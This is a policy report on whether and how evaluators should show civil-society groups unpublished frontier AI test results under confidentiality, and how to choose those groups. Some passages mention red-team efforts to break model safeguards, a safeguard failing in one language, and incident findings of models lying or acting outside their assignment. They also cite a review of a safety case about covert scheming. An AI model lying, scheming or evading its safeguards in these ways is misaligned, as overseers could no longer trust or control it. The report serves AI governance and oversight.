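# Consulting civil-society groups in confidence on unpublished frontier AI evaluations

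## Non-public AI evaluations and the groups asked about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers test these models before and after release to learn what they can do and how easily people could misuse them, and some governments run their own tests. They publish part of what they learn and withhold the rest because it could help an attacker, expose a company's methods or spoil the test for the next model. A non-public evaluation is a test, or the method or results of a test, that the developer or government holding it has not published.

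Developers and officials use this material to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Their decisions affect many people who had no part in the testing, and one way to hear from those people is to consult civil-society groups in confidence. These groups are non-profit bodies outside government and industry, such as rights groups, consumer bodies, trade unions and safety organisations. The government body or developer that runs the consultation (the convener) shows the groups some of the material on condition that they keep it confidential. They usually agree to this by signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what a person may reveal and to whom.

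### What an evaluation file contains

Evaluators typically give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some evaluations test for capability, some test for bad behaviour, and others examine the company's safety procedures. The resulting file has roughly five parts: capability results, the test method, the test questions, tests of safeguards, and findings about incidents.

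Capability results reach the public more often than the other parts do. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test using hard cybersecurity challenges, set at the level of an experienced professional. The model solved 11 of the 12 challenges in the first version of the set, but none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. This met Google's alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level, where it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google judged that the model had not reached that level and was acceptable for release.

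Anyone could quote only the eleven out of twelve, which sounds alarming, or only the zero out of thirteen, which sounds reassuring. Which score matters more depends on what the challenges were and why Google put its threshold where it did.

The method part of the file records how testers got the score. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lists its main techniques in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff use question sets that software can grade, and tasks that the model completes in many steps with tools. They also bring in experts to probe the model by hand (red teaming), and run trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine (uplift studies). Testers try to draw out the most a model can do by rewording prompts, retraining it on extra examples, adding software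 around it or breaking its safeguards. A full account of that work would tell readers how to extract a dangerous capability, and the institute treats such information as extremely sensitive.

Another reason to keep test questions secret is that if they reach the internet, a later model may learn the answers in training, making its score a poor measure of its ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. The institute published how models scored against PhD-level experts but withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

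Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get round a model's protections. The institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one of two models released six months apart as to break the other. A ratio like that is based on a collection of working attacks. Incident findings, the last part of the file, record behaviour that nobody asked for, such as a model lying or acting outside its assignment. Developers that find such behaviour might disclose it or postpone a release, according to NPR.

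### Who holds the results

Developers hold more unpublished evaluation results than anyone else, including much of what outsiders discover about their models. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), outside groups that tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google their analyses along with the raw data, prompts and responses, and Google's own specialists then rated the severity of the outputs. Developers share less with outside testers. OpenAI says it gave outside testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model and "select evaluation results", so even the testers saw only some of the results.

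The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023, and its trends report draws on research into more than 30 of them. It published those results mostly in aggregate and did not set out to compare developers. Its findings inform daily work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). That list does not include civil society, which the institute names elsewhere among the audiences that need the published findings.

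In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, compared outside testing at eight developers. It lists CAISI among the testers of GPT-5, with a remit covering the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards.

The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission and can request documents from developers. Outsiders cannot easily tell which test results it holds. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless they have already shown a model to be comparably safe or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The code binds only the developers that signed it, which is consistent with NPR's description of outside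 evaluation as something the EU recommends but does not require.

Outside evaluators hold unpublished material too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to a wide range of the companies' non-public information. An evaluator bound by an NDA cannot share such material, so in practice a developer or a government has to convene the consultation. A government that got its material from a developer may also need the developer's consent.

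### Evaluator, adviser and consulted group

"External experts" can mean people doing different jobs. An evaluator gets access to test a model or examine a developer's practices. A standing adviser has a continuing appointment and comments on plans and policy, whether or not a particular model is under discussion. A consulted group sees selected material and gives its views without testing the model.

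A pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute shows how much these jobs differ. The evaluators are the institute's own staff. They want a version of the model that does not refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular technical talks with the developer that cover its internal results. In return, the institute divides its staff into groups with named lists, gives each group only the information it needs, and uses code names for each main company and testing exercise. The evaluators must report back to the developer before release, but they choose which risks to test for.

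Before the model arrives, the institute writes up its risk models, tasks, scoring rules and the general form of the claims it expects to make. External advisers are among those who give feedback on this write-up, which they could do without seeing any results. Their comments inform the longer-term development of the tests and probably have little effect on the verdict on the model being evaluated. An adviser's continuing relationship with the institute also affects their independence, making frank private criticism easier and public criticism harder.

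The institute's published account mentions no consulted groups, so the following example is invented. Suppose a government institute has finished testing a model that its developer plans to release next month. It invites two people from each of 12 civil-society groups to read a summary of the results, a description of the method and a list of proposed safeguards, and asks them which harms the tests missed. The 24 readers have no access to the model itself. They must keep the material secret and comment on it honestly. They must also give their own members some account of what they did, but secrecy limits what they can say.

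*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time. Under this scheme, a consulted group gets some information and time but no access to the model. It cannot rerun a test to check a claim, and if the summary leaves out an awkward result, the 24 readers may have no way of finding out.

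Evaluators can test models themselves, but they depend on developers for access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model but got four, NPR reports. A voluntary standard in the field says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR has disclosed that its work with unpublished models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer's organisation, have even closer ties. Accenture's team at Anthropic will have employee-like access, and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. A consumer body or union that never needs access to the next model has less to lose by criticising a developer, but fewer ways to prove its point.

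### What each side wants

A developer wants to find its blind spots before the public does, and it wants people to believe its safety claims. Charnock and colleagues list both as benefits of giving evaluators wider access, and consultation would plausibly bring both too. A government also wants to prepare for what is coming. Developers and governments may also lack knowledge that outside groups have. Outside researchers who tested Gemini 2.5 examined democratic harms and radicalisation, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google had no internal evaluations matching those precise harms.

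Civil-society groups want to see evidence while it can still change a decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) criticised policy proposals that let companies pick which evaluations to run and did not ensure that the results led to meaningful action. A group that signs an NDA under such conditions may learn things it can neither use nor discuss. Some groups would rather have the documents made public. Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, is suing for information on a framework the White House could use to review advanced models (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A convener also gains something from being able to say that it consulted, whereas the groups gain only if their comments make a difference.

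The same three problems recur whenever outsiders see this kind of material:

- A leak, meaning any disclosure outside the agreed circle, deliberate or accidental, could give a competitor a company's design choices or give an attacker a way round its safeguards.
- Participants may be unrepresentative, because access tends to follow existing relationships, as the Ada Lovelace Institute found among evaluators.
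- The work takes up staff time, both for the convener's people who secure documents and answer questions and for small organisations that have few people to spare.

### The published record

A short search of published safety reports and press coverage found no account of civil-society groups reading unpublished frontier AI results in a purely consultative role. A longer search might find one, and an NDA can keep the consultation itself secret, so the lack of accounts is only weak evidence that nobody has tried this.

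Google's reports come closest in wording to describing consultation with civil society, and Google's is the only entry that mentions civil society among the eight developers the Future of Life Institute compared. But the unnamed organisations in *Gemini 2.5* were evaluators, whom Google paid for their time. They had several weeks with the model, could turn off its safety filters and devised their own methods. Google and other developers promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as civil society take part in assessing risks, as Fortune (2025) reported, but a developer can keep that promise by saying that no outsiders took part.

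Civil-society experts have also helped to design the rules for access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts from civil society, government and industry, through three workshops and individual consultations. The experts were consulted on how third parties should get access, not on a particular model's results.

The nearest documented case is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, or a less capable one, causing a catastrophe by automating research. On March 6, 2026, it gave a small METR team an unpublished supplement, which included an internal review of the report and the questions from a staff survey. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared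 Slack channel. It sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. METR and Anthropic had a mutual NDA, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Anthropic made no redactions and let METR say throughout that a review was under way.

METR's findings suggest that reviewers can contribute without access to the model. Most of Anthropic's own capability tests had become too easy to be informative, so its argument relied on the survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance from 0% to just under 50%. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct the public version. Neither fault takes machine-learning expertise to spot, so a trade union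 or consumer body that runs surveys could have found both if given the questionnaire and the answers.

The case still falls short of a consultation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, would class it as a confirmatory assessment, in which outsiders check how a developer did its work and whether its conclusions are well supported. A consulted group might face a broader question, such as whether the developer is worrying about the right harms. METR is also an experienced evaluator with its own test results. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including those results. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, so readers with only the report could not have confirmed that the risk was very low.

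Outsiders can do some useful review without confidential access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reviews a published Google DeepMind argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers raised substantive new concerns, but they could not see the engineering documents behind the argument, if any existed. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. If each of the 12 invented groups worked to that depth, they would need about 48 person-months in total, so a convener has to ask them a much narrower question.

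Direct evidence is scarce, so a convener has to rely on similar cases. Evaluators' agreements show what secrecy terms developers and non-profits have accepted, but most of those non-profits have technical staff and a reason to want access again. EU advisory bodies and older trade-policy consultations are better evidence on whom to invite and how to run meetings, though they involved a different kind of secret.

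## Deciding whether to consult in confidence and what to show

A convener that holds an unpublished evaluation can publish it in full, publish it with redactions, show it to outside groups in confidence, or keep it within government and the developer. Most evaluation files mix harmless facts with dangerous ones, so the convener will usually need more than one of these options for the same file.

### The case for each option

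Full publication lets anyone check the work, including people the convener would not have thought to invite, and leaves everyone free to criticise it because nobody has signed an NDA. At present outsiders often have little to check. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, frequently mention outside evaluators only in the abstract and give few details of their methods. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, the research group Epoch AI found that developers often disclose so little about their biological tests that outsiders cannot know what the tests measure. Epoch accepted that developers may be trying to keep dangerous information from spreading, but doubted that this fully explained their secrecy.

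More openness does produce more scrutiny. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described their chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, and checks each for omissions. This comparison was possible because the developers had published the reports. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. Both results together would show what the model could do if the safeguards failed and how much the safeguards achieve.

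Redaction keeps most of these benefits when only a few details are harmful. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets out a way to do this for independent organisations that would assess AI companies under an oversight body. The company and the oversight body would get the full report. The public would get a statement with required sections on what the assessment covered, its overall result and its limitations, so a company could not announce a good result and leave out the limitations.

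People disagree about what to cut, however. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings says the facts that AI companies most want to protect can also be the ones a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Readers also need to know where the cuts are. METR left some supporting context out of its *Frontier Risk Report* without marking each omission, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out, so readers cannot tell which passages are incomplete.

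Keeping material inside makes most sense when it describes a weakness that an attacker could use today and the developer has not yet fixed. Every extra reader could leak it, and a reader who cannot help with the repair adds risk for no gain. Concern about national security also leads governments to withhold material. In June 2026 US officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

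Secrecy of this kind seldom excludes everyone equally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large developers had read the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models, while open-source developers largely had not. The administration later refused to give Protect Democracy key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

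Confidential consultation can bring in knowledge that neither the developer nor the government has, while they can still use it. It also lets the convener show the groups more than it could safely publish. A domestic-abuse charity, for instance, might know that controlling partners rarely ask openly how to stalk someone and instead ask how to find a lost phone. If the testers had tried only open requests, the charity could point out the gap in an afternoon, and the testers could add disguised requests before release.

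### Does consultation lend a decision legitimacy?

The main objection to consulting in confidence is that it lends a decision legitimacy while silencing the groups best placed to criticise it. Suppose that nine of the 12 groups in the invented example conclude that the developer should not release the model next month. The developer releases it anyway and announces that the government consulted 12 civil-society groups. The announcement is true, but many readers will take it to mean that the groups were broadly content. The nine groups cannot correct that impression without revealing what they read or said in the sessions.

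Without the invitation, the nine would have known less about the model but been free to say everything they knew. Now that they have signed, they may hesitate to use even public sources, because the developer might ask where they really learned something. Evaluators can end up in a similar position. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, some agreements contain an exit clause that lets the developer withhold adverse findings, so the public learns only that a review took place.

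Companies have a motive to want that kind of credit. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in *Going public* (2023) that public participation may appeal to companies hoping to repair their reputations. It interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three experts on participation. The practitioners saw participation as a way to make their technology benefit people, so their motives were not simply cynical. But their companies used it only occasionally, commercial secrecy limited what they could do, and they felt cut off from the product and research teams.

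A sincere convener can therefore get credit for consulting without the groups' comments affecting the release decision, if its staff cannot get those comments to the person who makes it. The interviews are several years old and concerned public participation in general, so they are indirect evidence about confidential sessions with organised groups.

Defenders of confidential consultation can reply that advice given before release can still change the release, whereas public criticism usually arrives once people are already using the model. A standards specialist told NPR that developers can test a model, fix what they find and test it again before deciding whether to release it. Outside findings do reach developers at this stage. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute found, according to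 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Those findings came from an evaluator with access to the models, though, and a developer can list a vulnerability without fixing it.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, 2026) collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

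For each of the 179 findings that met its preset criteria for significant risk, the team then looked for a response from the company. A response counted only if the company had taken a specific and proportionate step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and had publicly credited the finding. The team found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of the 40 led to binding action.

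These figures do not show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings, because a developer that quietly fixed a fault, or announced a fix without crediting the finder, counts as not responding. The team also worked from published reports, so it could not count advice that outsiders gave in private. Confidential consultation would probably do badly on the same measure even if it worked well, because a developer cannot easily credit advice that everyone has agreed to keep secret. A group that wants to know whether its advice made a difference should ask before signing how the convener will respond to its recommendations.

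The objection is right when the developer has already settled the release, when the convener has no say over it, or when the groups are not allowed even to say that they disagreed. Outsiders can easily miss a convener's lack of influence. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the US government's restrictions took it offline, yet its evaluations appear to have had little influence on what happened. A group advising CAISI that week would probably have had little influence either.

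The reply is right when the person who decides on release has agreed to wait for the groups' comments and could still delay the model, limit access to it or add a safeguard. A promise to "take views into account" is not nearly enough.

### What outside groups can add

Waiting for comments is worthwhile only if the groups know something useful. Some evidence on this comes from Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, who compared 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model with 248 later sources. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources entirely, and developers had a hand in the rest. The researchers scored the reports on seven subjects:

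- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A report scored 0 if it did not mention a subject, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

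Part of that gap probably comes from how the team collected its sources. A developer's report covers a whole model, and its average score fell whenever it left out one of the seven subjects. The team found outside papers by searching for each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, which are likely to explain their subject in detail. The scores also measure how much a report explains, not how good the test was.

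The team's interviews with 10 people at model developers suggest why the developers' reports are thin. One interviewee said developers often run social-impact evaluations only if these support product adoption, directly affect business metrics or meet a legal requirement. Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad.

Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but they cannot learn from testing how much energy its training used or who labelled its data. Only 15 of the developers' 186 reports (8%) covered data and moderation labour, and outside evaluations of it were also largely absent. One interviewee from a non-profit developer wanted ways for people without technical training to contribute their experience of such work.

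The value of a confidential session therefore varies by group. An anti-discrimination group that could test the model after release mainly gains time. A trade union that sees figures on data workers learns facts it could not get elsewhere. A typical safety file doesn't include those figures, so the convener would have to ask the developer for them. Reuel and colleagues left joint evaluations in fields such as biosecurity out of their data, so their results don't show whether civil-society groups could improve a test for weapons knowledge.

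### A decision test

Before drafting an invitation, a convener can ask whether a decision is still open, whether outside knowledge would be relevant to it, and whether disclosing the finding itself would be harmful, or only disclosing its details.

A decision is open if the convener can name it, name the person who will make it and give the last date on which comments can affect it. A developer that has already decided on a release may still have open decisions about who gets access first or which safeguards to add. If no decision is open, the convener should publish what it safely can and not ask anyone to sign an NDA.

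Outside knowledge is relevant to a decision if the convener can describe something a group might say that would change the outcome. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice from France's evaluation institute, which tells evaluators who are short of time or staff to start with the decision their work will inform and ask what results would change the next step. If the only open question is how to repair a known flaw, engineers can answer it better than a consumer body, and the convener should keep the material internal until they have finished.

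A finding can be harmful to publish in itself, or only because of its details, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose the institute finds that a model can do a cyber task at a professional's level. Announcing this would give an attacker little practical help, because the danger lies in the prompts that drew out the ability. The institute could therefore publish the finding without the prompts and invite comments from everyone. But if the institute finds that the model's safeguards fail in one language, an attacker who learned this would only need to switch languages. The institute should keep that finding secret until the developer fixes the fault. Groups that work with speakers of the language could advise in confidence on who is most at risk until then.

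Confidential consultation is therefore right only when a decision is still open, outside knowledge could change it, and the groups cannot give useful advice without seeing something that would do harm if made public. The invented consultation with 12 groups meets these conditions for part of its file. The developer has a month before release, and the institute wants to know which harms its tests missed, but the groups can answer that without seeing everything.

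### Sorting a five-item file

*What information should AI evaluators share?* is the closest thing to official guidance on what to share. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute wrote it, and ISED, Canada's industry ministry, published it online. It is part of a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the EU. The EU, French and Singaporean members wrote companion pieces. The UK AI Security Institute calls the Canadian piece a case for maximum transparency.

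The Canadian institute treats openness as the default, so evaluators need a reason for each thing they withhold. At a minimum, it wants them to state the purpose of a test, outline the method, identify the model and its settings, explain the limits of the results and disclose conflicts of interest. It would let them withhold test material with dangerous content, findings from attempts to break safeguards if they would help an attacker, and test questions that a later model might learn in training.

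How much an evaluator shares also depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the results. Trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers can get more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities to fix. The Canadian institute does not say which of these groups a trade union or a charity belongs to. It would share methods of breaking safeguards only with trustworthy parties that have an established role in improving safety, such as developers and government institutes. A cautious convener would take this to mean that it can show civil-society groups some sensitive results but no working attacks. The guidance is a non-binding blog post, argued from principle.

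In the invented example, the institute could apply the guidance and the decision test to its file as follows.

| Item | What the institute does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability level | Publishes it | The public needs it to judge the release, and it gives an attacker no instructions |
| Method | Shows it in confidence and publishes an outline | The groups need the detail to see what the tests missed, but a full public account could help people draw out dangerous abilities |
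| Test questions | Withholds them | Some are dangerous in themselves, and a leak could spoil the others for testing later models |
| Unfixed safeguard weakness | Shows its likely effects in confidence and withholds the attack | The groups can say who would suffer if the weakness remained, but only the people fixing it need the steps |
| Release date | Shows it in confidence | The groups need to know how long their advice can still count, and the date is commercially sensitive until release |

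The institute should publish the capability level by release day at the latest, unless the level itself would reveal something attackers could immediately use. The published level should include a margin of error. In the Canadian institute's example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on similar sets of questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that scored 87 might be no better.

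The public outline of the method can cover what the institute measured, how it scored the answers and which version of the model it tested. The 24 readers would also see which scenarios the testers tried, in which languages, and what sort of user they had in mind. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to make clear whether a test represents a typical user, a specialist or someone malicious. A consumer body can judge whether the "typical user" resembles the people who ring its helpline. Neither the public outline nor the confidential version needs to include the techniques that testers used to draw out dangerous abilities.

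Reading the test questions would not spoil them for later models, but a leaked copy could. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's joint advice to outside evaluators, recognises that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. To find harms the tests miss, the groups mostly need a list of topics. The institute can also explain how testers wrote and checked the questions, and give a few made-up examples. If a group suspects a problem with the wording, the institute could show it some harmless questions from the test and then stop using them.

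The unfixed weakness is the hardest item to decide whether to show. If the developer has firmly committed to fixing it before release, the institute can reasonably withhold it altogether, because the groups would have nothing to advise on. If the developer instead plans to release the model with the weakness and rely on monitoring its users, that choice may matter more than anything else in the file. The institute should then tell the groups what harm the weakness allows, how much skill an attack takes and what the developer plans to do about it. It should leave out the steps of the attack and anything else that would help an attacker find the weakness, such as the language in which the safeguards fail. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, the institute can publish what it told the groups.

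The release date interests competitors and investors more than attackers, and it stops being sensitive on the day of release. Groups that know the date can judge whether their comments will arrive in time. If the developer won't let the institute share the date, the institute can set a deadline for comments instead, provided that whoever decides on the release has agreed to read the comments before deciding.

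## Choosing groups that represent those affected

After the invented institute sorts its file, it has to choose the 12 groups that will read the file. That choice largely determines what the institute will hear. Twelve digital-rights organisations based in the capital could tell it a lot about privacy law but very little about fraud against pensioners, however well it ran the sessions.

### Coverage, range of views and expertise

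Participants are representative to the extent that, together, they cover the people affected, the range of views and the expertise the question needs. They can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a convener should test each separately. The convener should apply these tests to the participants as a whole, since few groups could pass all three alone.

The convener first lists the people who stand to gain or lose if the developer releases the model, rather than starting from a list of well-known groups. These might include people whom an abuser could track with the model's help, or speakers of languages in which its safeguards work badly. The convener then checks whether anyone in the consultation regularly deals with those people. Even a large body may have only one member that represents an affected group. ERGO Network's *Roma voices enter EU AI governance* describes the network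 as the only Roma civil-society organisation in the AI Act Advisory Forum, whose 174 appointed members advise the European Commission on the EU's main AI law.

The groups consulted have to include some that oppose the convener, the developer or the release itself. They also have to include some that want the model soon, such as an organisation of blind people whose members would use it to read letters. A convener can check the selection by asking which of the groups would argue against each option still open. If none would object to releasing the model on schedule, the selection is too narrow.

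Relevant expertise depends on the question and may have little to do with AI. EU law is narrower, requiring the forum's members to have "recognised expertise in the field of AI", according to the European Commission's *Article 67*. Such a criterion can exclude groups that represent affected people, such as a charity that runs a helpline for fraud victims but may never have published anything on AI. ERGO could offer a communications manager who is also its contact person for AI, but many small groups have nobody in that role. Instead of requiring AI expertise from every group, the convener can recruit one or two technically strong groups and have its own staff explain the tests to the others.

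### Why secrecy favours familiar groups

People will blame an official who invites a group that leaks, but nobody notices when a point of view is missing from a confidential session. Officials therefore have good reason to invite groups that have kept secrets before, and those are mostly groups their office already knows.

Groups that have long worked with a convener tend to share some of its assumptions, or at least to want the relationship to last. Critics have worked with it less, and their press releases can look to an official like evidence that they would leak confidential findings. The resulting invitation list favors groups that agree with the convener, though the official may believe it favors discreet ones. Friendly groups can still know a lot about the people they serve, so the list may include enough expertise and cover the affected populations, but its range of views is too narrow.

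The Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that evaluators' access follows existing relationships fits this account. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026) offers some further support. In it, 30 organisations and five individuals complained to the head of the EU AI Office that the Commission had still not set up the forum. They wrote that without it, contributing effectively often required established networks, knowledge of the institutions and closeness to Brussels, which created barriers for groups working with the communities most affected. The signatories had reason to stress the problem because they wanted a working forum, and they were describing ordinary consultations rather than confidential ones. Secrecy would plausibly make the barriers worse, because groups can't ask to join a consultation they don't know about.

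The UK government faced a similar complaint in 2023. Shortly before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and rights groups, signed an open letter to the prime minister. They objected that the government had involved civil society selectively and marginalised the workers and communities that AI affects most. The summit was an invitation-only diplomatic event, so the episode shows how critics respond to a closed guest list but is little guide to reviews of test results.

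Some hostile groups may have more reason to leak, but the convener can deal with this through terms that bind every participant equally. The risk also depends on how many people see the material. The convener can still exclude a group that has broken a confidentiality agreement before, but it should record the reason so that someone can later check whether the group was really excluded for being critical.

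### Four ways to choose

A convener can invite groups directly, publish an open call, ask networks to nominate, or draw lots within categories. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | Who decides | Time needed | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The convener | Days | The convener picks groups it already trusts |
| Open call with criteria | The convener, within its published criteria | Weeks to months | Only groups that hear of the call and have time to apply can get in |
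| Nomination by networks | Coalitions of groups | A week or two | Networks put forward their own members |
| Lottery within categories | Chance, once the convener has set the categories | Days, if a pool exists | A bad list of categories produces a bad table |

The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) normally require officials running an open call to publish the selection criteria, including any interests they want represented, and to leave the call open for at least four weeks. Officials should aim for a balance of expertise, geography and interests. They can depart from this procedure in urgent cases. If they decide against a public call, they must publish objective criteria for choosing people another way.

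An open call does not guarantee balanced membership. When the Commission issued these rules, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) that they left big business free to dominate the groups. An open call can also be deliberately narrow. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* sought senior people, in particular from AI developers, investors and industry, for a forum on competitiveness, sovereignty and security, so few charities would think it was meant for them.

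Open calls can also be slow. The Commission accepted applications for the Advisory Forum from 17 July to 14 September 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission ppens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025). It announced the members on 1 June 2026. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a seat on the forum, argues in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the delay deprived the Commission of structured advice while it was working on guidelines for high-risk systems and on changes to the Act.

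The hypothetical institute has only a month before release, and a call that runs for the four-week minimum would use up nearly all of it. The institute therefore needs to run the call before it has a model to discuss. The Commission's rules offer two ways to do this, a permanently open call and a reserve list of suitable candidates. With either, the institute could have a pool of willing groups ready when a file arrives.

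Letting networks nominate groups takes some of the choice away from the convener. ECNL coordinated the letter about the forum, and the signatories included the European Disability Forum, the European Network Against Racism, the consumer body BEUC and a federation of public-service unions. A convener that asked such a coalition for names could reach several constituencies with one message. But it would probably miss groups that belong to no network, and the coalition would favour some groups over others.

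Drawing lots among the groups in a category stops anyone from choosing the friendliest one. The Commission did not use a lottery for its AI advisory bodies, so the argument for using one is based on reasoning and some arithmetic.

### How often a random draw misses people

Suppose a constituency, such as groups working with speakers of minority languages, makes up 10% of a large pool. If the convener filled 12 seats at random, the chance that none would go to that constituency is 0.9^12, or about 28%. With 24 seats the chance falls to 8%, and the convener would need 29 seats to bring it below 5%.

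The hypothetical consultation has 24 readers, two from each of 12 groups. If the institute draws groups rather than individual readers, the second reader from each group adds no new constituency, so the 28% figure does not change.

Random selection is more likely to leave out a constituency when the convener wants several represented. If five constituencies each make up 10% of the pool, filling 12 seats at random leaves out at least one of them about 85% of the time. With 24 seats, the figure is still about 35%. The risk is somewhat lower in a small pool. For example, if eight of 80 groups represent a single constituency, 12 random seats include none of them about 26% of the time.

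Without adding seats overall, the convener can reserve one for each constituency that must be represented. It fills each reserved seat by drawing lots among the eligible groups, so the constituency is sure to be represented as long as one of them accepts. Adding seats instead would give more people the chance to leak the material, and a constituency might still be left out.

When seats are reserved by category, the convener still decides which categories get one. A draw can stop officials from choosing between two disability organisations, but they can still decide beforehand that disability does not need a seat. They should publish the list of categories when they build the pool, before they know which groups will be drawn, and let applicants argue that a category is missing.

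### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet some of their duties under the AI Act. About 1,000 participants helped draw it up, and an early written consultation drew nearly 430 submissions. Independent chairs wrote successive drafts and took comments on them. The participants discussed draft rules rather than unpublished test results, so the process provides evidence about who gets heard but little about secrecy.

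With that many participants, coverage was much wider than it could be in any confidential session. However, providers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops. There was a practical case for these, since the providers would have to carry out the commitments and knew what was feasible, but they also let the providers meet the drafters without their critics present.

In the third draft of the code, the chairs moved risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, into an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". 5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and others (2025), in *Civil society's urgent warning*, objected that this let developers choose whether to investigate such risks, and that independent assessors would then look mainly at the risks the developer had picked. The signatories acknowledged many gains from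 the process, but feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the code so that more companies would sign it.

Industry complained that the code demanded too much. Meta refused to sign the finished version in July 2025, arguing that it went far beyond the AI Act. Complaints from both sides could mean that the chairs had found a fair compromise, or that one side had far more influence and still wanted more.

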